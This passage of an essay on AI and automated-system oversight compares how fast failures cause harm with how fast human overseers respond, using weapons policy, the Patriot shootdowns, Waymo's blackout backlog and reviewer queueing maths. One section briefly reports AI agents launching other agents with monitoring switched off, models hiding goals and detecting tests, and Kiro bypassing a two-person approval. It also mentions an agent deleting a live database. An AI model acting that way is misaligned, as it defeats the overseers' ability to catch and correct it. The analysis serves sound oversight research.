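Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between those who design oversight and those who carry it out. Providers must build oversight measures into a system or describe them to the deployer, but in their view the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put complex measures into practice. This is debatable, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent overseers. But it leaves them free to organise their own staff. A provider might test its stop button with one person watching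 one agent, and a deployer might then assign one person to watch 20.

### "Appropriate" human judgment over weapons

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced the 2012 version, which came from a working group led by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst. Scharre (2023) calls the 2023 version the first major update. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

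That phrase does not require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for repeating the phrase without clarifying it.

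The directive comes closer to requiring a time margin when it defines an operator-supervised weapon, or one with a human on the loop. The operator must be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if it has malfunctioned. The directive gives no figures for acceptable damage or response time, but designers must consider both to meet this definition. The directive also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

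The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption has a practical reason, but it means that some of the weapons that leave operators the least time to intervene do not go through this review.

This wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defense secretary, a US senator had raised concerns that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Outsiders would find it hard to check how any version works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions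 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has applied the directive to.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

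On the night of 22–23 March, a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats rather than how to recognise a false alarm. They fired, killing the two airmen in the jet. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

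In this case people were in the loop, but they had only a minute, which was too short to find out that the computer was wrong. Waiting also looked dangerous, because a real missile would have hit them.

On 2 April, another battery's screen showed what seemed to be a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to ready their launchers. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The crew had authority to withhold fire but did not realise that their last chance to use it was before they readied the launchers.

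The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board also blamed unreliable electronic identification of friendly aircraft and poor links that kept crews from seeing what was happening beyond their own battery.

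Directive 3000.09 did not exist in 2003, and its requirement for human judgment might not have prevented either shootdown, because commanders had already used judgment when they chose where to put the batteries, which mode to use and what the crews could fire at. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and training would probably have helped more. A test with thousands of friendly flights and few missiles could have exposed the system's weakness in identifying aircraft, and crews could have practised handling false tracks.

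### How much damage before people regain control?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre compares weapons by how much damage they could do after a failure before a person regains control. With a human in the loop, a fault can cause one wrong attack before the operator refuses the next. With a human on the loop, the wrong attacks can continue until the operator stops them. If nobody can reach the weapon, they can continue until it runs out of ammunition.

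Suppose a battery holds 16 missiles and a fault makes it fire one immediately and another every 10 seconds. Four missiles will have launched if the crew regains control after 35 seconds, and all 16 if it takes three minutes. Ten batteries running the same software could all fail together under the same conditions, so Scharre also counts how many copies of a weapon share a flaw.

This comparison is more useful than asking whether a human is "involved", because it shows how much more harm a slower response allows. But it applies only if the person recognises the failure. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were firing at a missile, so they might well have approved a second shot.

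### Who takes the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm when they cannot do so. He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices, and found that most research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty system look acceptable, so a government may adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

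Many of the officials Green discusses have time to think, so his evidence is mainly about poor judgment rather than slow reactions. A longer time margin would not fix poor judgment. But his argument also applies to fast systems. If harm takes nine seconds and the overseer needs ten minutes to respond, having an overseer reassures the public but does not prevent the harm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the operator may take the blame when such a system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. She calls the operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where public accounts stressed human error although the operators had misleading information or an automated system had suddenly handed them control.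 Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning by the legal scholar Melanie Fink that overseers could become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent.

A later court case partly supports Elish. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving and cut the safety staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

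The driver was partly to blame, since investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful drives, and Mackworth's clock test had shown that people do this badly. Blaming only the driver would give a company little reason to change that arrangement.

### Can a duty to oversee force a better design?

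A duty to oversee can also constrain the designer. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, because the provider could not show that people oversee it effectively. They wrote in April 2026 that this was already the law, but because of the delay it will not bind new high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The same reasoning could apply to speed. If no overseer could respond in time, the provider would have to slow the agent down, make its actions reversible, add automatic protection or keep it off the market.

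*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) says users should be able to intervene quickly and for a limited time, after which the system resumes its work. A driver using automatic parking might pause the car while a group of small children walks past. The driver loses only a few seconds, so has less reason to hesitate than Knight Capital's staff had. Such a brief pause could shorten response time because people can use it before they are sure something is wrong, but only if the system can wait safely.

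Companies may not choose this route, however, because hiring an overseer can be cheaper than redesigning a product. The duty is more likely to change the design if the company has to prove that oversight works. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. For a fast system, that evidence would have to include how long real overseers take to respond when they do not know a fault is coming.

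Slower designs can also get people killed. The Defense Science Board recommended changing the Patriot so that operators had more control over its major actions. That change would have been worthwhile in 2003, when there were about 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. In a mass missile attack, the crew and the people they were defending could die because of the extra seconds that operator control takes.

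## Can the gap show in advance which systems people can oversee?

PocketOS had already lost its data when it learned that nobody could have stopped the deletion of its database. A company that estimated the gap between time to harm and human response time before deploying a system could decide which failures to leave to people and which need another safeguard.

### Making the time margin a condition of use

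In the strictest version of this idea, a company would list the serious failures its system could have and estimate the time to harm and the response latency for each. It could rely on people to stop a failure only if the chance of their responding too late, calculated much as nuclear analysts calculate it, was below a set limit such as 1 percent. For any other failure, the company would need a different safeguard or have to keep the system out of jobs where that failure could occur.

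Inspectors could check the company's figures. If the company says its staff can stop an agent within 20 minutes, an inspector can trigger a harmless fault without warning and time their response.

The nearest published version is in Besanson's *SARC* (2026), which describes software for enforcing legal limits on AI agents while they run. When an agent proposes an action that needs a person's ruling, the request joins a queue. Besanson compares the average wait with the action's *reversibility window*, the time people have to undo it before that becomes harder or more expensive. If the wait is longer than the window, the designer has to add reviewers, refer cases earlier or block that type of action. If nobody is free in time, the software refuses the action. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 10 minutes for a manager's decision and lapses if none comes.

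AI companies already record some of the times needed to measure the gap. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose how long it takes to flag an agent's action, start reviewing it and fix the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. That last stage took about nine tenths of the total response time, so a faster alarm would have saved very little time.

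### What speed adds to autonomy, generality and intelligence

Other proposals sort AI systems by what they can do. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sorts them by autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing at expert level). He argues that the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three, and proposes the strictest rules for those.

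A system strong in only one property would fall into the second-lowest of Aguirre's five tiers. Its developer could train it without permission, though regulators might ask for a safety case before anyone used it. Aguirre gives financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy and counts an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic systems.

Ranking systems by time margin would give a different order from ranking them by generality or intelligence. Knight Capital's order-splitting program was neither general nor intelligent, but it probably lost millions of dollars within about a minute. A narrow system in a fast market can leave people no time to intervene, while a much more capable system that only drafts reports for a committee may leave them weeks.

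Aguirre proposes a speed limit on computation, under which no AI system could use more than 10²⁰ arithmetic operations a second. By Aguirre's conversion, that is roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Knight's eight servers were far below this limit. How much computation an action takes is a poor guide to how fast it does harm, since an agent can delete a database with one short command.

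This is only a minor criticism of Aguirre, who worries mainly about systems that could permanently escape human control. The classification also allows exceptions. An AI system with expert knowledge of viruses would probably go into a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. A negative time margin could be another reason to move a narrow system up.

However, a long margin would be a poor reason to move a highly capable system down. Each margin applies to a failure that somebody has thought of, and a general system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Aguirre also wants guarantees about autonomous systems to include a probability and a reason to believe it. The chance of a late response could be one such probability, but only for the listed failures.

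### Fast failures in slow systems

A single margin for a whole system can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for office work and estimates four margins:

| Failure | Time to harm | Response latency | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the live database | 9 seconds | 30 minutes | About −30 minutes |
| Puts a wrong email in a 10-minute outbox | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
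| Pays a false invoice | 1 day | 2 days | −1 day |
| Orders too much stock | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

The average margin across the four failures is a little over three days, but people would respond too late in two of them. A single failure can also change speed as it develops. In the Spanish blackout, half an hour of manageable swings was followed by a cascade that lasted seconds.

The obvious remedy is to estimate a separate margin for each failure, and for each phase of a failure if its speed changes. Besanson's method is already this specific, because the designer sets a separate window for each type of action. The company could then let the agent send emails and order stock under human supervision, but remove its permission to delete the database.

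Listing failures separately takes more work and gives the company more room to choose what goes on the list. It could divide a dangerous failure into several mild ones, or leave out an awkward case as too unlikely. An outside reviewer could catch some of this by comparing the list with past incidents in similar systems. Some failures would still be missing, especially in the first systems of their kind.

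### When competition uses up the margin

A margin can also shrink after somebody has measured it. Pistillo and colleagues describe this happening inside AI companies, where agents now do much of the research and engineering. As the agents get faster, the steps people still perform take up more of the total time. They quote Anthropic's finding that around 80 percent of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input.

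Suppose a job takes 10 hours, including 2 hours of checks by people. Dropping the checks would cut it to 8 hours, making it 1.25 times as fast. If AI then shortens the other 8 hours to half an hour, the same checks take up 80 percent of the remaining time, and dropping them would make the job five times as fast. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. The checks take as long as before, but keeping them now slows the company far more relative to a rival that drops them.

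John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, extends the point to whole organisations in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Companies, armies and governments run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each AI company can slow only its own work. A company that kept a generous margin might therefore lose business to one that did not.

Schulman suggests a "leash", a limit built into AI systems that makes them ask for human approval before any important decision. He calls the idea deeply flawed, but thinks the alternatives are too. Competition could still push a company to loosen its leash to go faster, so the limit would work better as a rule for everyone. American trading halts apply on every exchange at once for a similar reason.

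The measurement is still useful under competition, but each result will go out of date. The company would have to repeat its tests after a new model, a cut in staff or a change in the agent's permissions. If those tests show that the margin for a failure has fallen from 40 minutes to 15 in a year, the company also has some warning that it will soon need automatic protection.

### Systems that find faster routes or hide their faults

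Unlike most of the faults discussed so far, a sufficiently capable AI system might try to avoid notice. It might also find a quicker route to harm than any on the company's list. It could therefore lengthen the response latency and shorten the time to harm at once.

Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models are getting better at hiding unwanted goals and at recognising when somebody is testing them. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to misbehave. OpenAI's agents have also launched other agents with the monitoring switched off. Response times measured in drills would be too short for such cases, because people in a drill respond to an alarm that works.

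*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) offers a partial answer. Any system, however intelligent, has to wait for the results of physical experiments, and major breakthroughs take months or years of experiments. Institutions can add delays by requiring authorisation before anyone hands over control of important infrastructure. The paper argues that these delays slow a very capable system more than an ordinary one, because the capable system has less wasted time to absorb them.

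This argument is persuasive for harms that depend on new science, such as designing an unfamiliar weapon, but much less so for harms that need no experiments, such as breaking into a computer through a known flaw. A required delay also protects people only if the agent cannot bypass it. Kiro, for example, bypassed Amazon's two-person approval.

Companies can at least test how well people find hidden faults. US airport security adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must test disguised samples whose correct results are already known. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in AI agents' work, such as a code change that contains a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no published test like this on human reviewers at AI companies.

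They also warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect flaws, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted flaws are also ones that a person thought of and agreed to reveal afterwards. So for a system that might conceal its faults, a negative margin is good evidence that people cannot be the main safeguard, but a positive margin is only weak evidence that they can.

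### Too many cases for one reviewer

People can also be too slow when every individual case leaves them plenty of time. If one person reviews requests from many agents, each request may have to wait behind others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to calculate the wait:

average wait = [load / (1 − load)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average time per case

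The load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases need. The number c is the standard deviation of case length divided by the average length, and it measures how much the cases vary. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random.

Suppose one reviewer takes an average of 2 minutes per case. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, so c is 1. At 50 percent load, the average wait is 2 minutes, and the review brings the total to 4 minutes. At 90 percent load, the average wait is 18 minutes and the total is 20.

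| Load | Cases an hour | Average total time | Time within which 99% of cases finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 10 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 20 minutes | 92 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 40 minutes | 184 minutes |

Going from 15 to 27 cases an hour less than doubles the work but makes the average total time per case five times as long. At 100 percent load or more, the queue keeps growing. Greater variety in the cases also lengthens the queue. If c were 2 instead of 1, the average total time at 90 percent load would be 47 minutes, although the reviewer would still spend an average of 2 minutes on each case.

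These figures show a weakness in Besanson's test, which compares the reversibility window with the average wait. With a 20-minute window and a load of 90 percent, the average wait is 18 minutes, so the system passes. But about 37 percent of cases would take longer than 20 minutes, including the review. To keep late cases below 1 percent, the company would have to hold the load to about 54 percent, or 16 cases an hour. The reviewer would then be idle for nearly half the day, which a manager looking for savings might well see as waste.

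Reviewers can shorten the queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational because each minute spent on one case delays all the others. A busy reviewer passes more of the cases that look fairly safe and spends less time on the rest. Measured latency may then fall while oversight gets worse. Some missed errors also come back later as repair work, which adds to the load.

A sudden incident can produce more flags than reviewers can handle. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' work a week, chosen from roughly 100,000 that automatic monitors flag. If an incident added 5,000 flags that needed human review, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but they would need to be about a hundred times faster to finish within a week.

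### Waymo's queue in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by Waymo, describes how the company's driverless taxis there responded. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

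Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would probably have shown a comfortable margin. The queueing formula would also have underestimated the wait, because it assumes that requests arrive independently, and the power cut made many cars send requests at once. If 100 cars send requests in the same minute and five people each need 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits about 10 minutes.

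Waymo's account gives no waiting times, but city officials have supplied some figures. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's own data. Some cars blocked fire engines and buses. Emergency dispatchers, who could have reported the harm, also had to wait in a queue. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and blamed the surge in requests for both delays, according to the county transport agency SFCTA.

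Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars could cross dark junctions but there were too few people to answer them. But the software also determined what a car did while it waited, and a car stopped in traffic may be safe for its passenger but endanger someone waiting for a fire engine. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether simply stopping in traffic should count as a safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he wants the industry's definition to set a minimum standard.

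Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue by removing some human checks. It also means engineers have to judge in advance when crossing is safe.

### Limiting the reviewers' load

A company could instead limit how much work reaches each reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per person for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week for a team, so that reviewers never have to rush, no matter how many cases arrive.

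A cap protects the quality of each review, but the system still has to handle the excess cases. *Flow-by-Flow* sends them down a separate path, which can develop its own queue. The system can hold a purchase order until Monday or refuse it, but it can do neither with a taxi in the middle of a junction. A cap would therefore have helped Waymo only if the cars had a better place to wait.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planting errors among real cases while reviewers carry their normal workload, then comparing what they catch with what people catch when they have enough time. A company that tested only rested reviewers with short queues would not learn how long reviewers take to respond under normal conditions.

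### What a usable assessment would record

Besides time, a reviewer needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also considers how often people have to intervene, and how much effort and money each intervention takes. A drill can test most of this at once if it counts a response only when the fault stops. It should use the people who will do the job and the information they will have. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, somebody who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command.

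For each serious failure, six entries would cover the main points. The night shift at the imaginary waterworks, where one operator looks after three plants, might produce this record:

| Entry | Waterworks at night |
|---|---|
| Failure | A faulty sensor makes the controller add too much alkali |
| Onset | 10:00 |
| First visible sign | An alarm on the operator's screen, by 10:12 |
| Point of no return | 10:35, the last moment for a command to close the valve in time |
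| Tested latency | 45 minutes in unannounced drills, with the slowest result recorded too |
| Simultaneous cases | Up to three, if all the plants use the same type of sensor |

The record should list the onset and the first visible sign separately, because the gap between them can make up most of the latency. When Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the police, more than two months passed between the two. The record should also include the date and describe the staffing and software at the time.

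The last entry is the easiest to forget. At night, one faulty plant lets 15 cubic metres of bad water into the mains. If all three sensors fail together and the operator deals with the plants in turn, the valves close at 10:45, 11:00 and 11:15. The total is 180 cubic metres, four times the 45 cubic metres expected from three separate drills.
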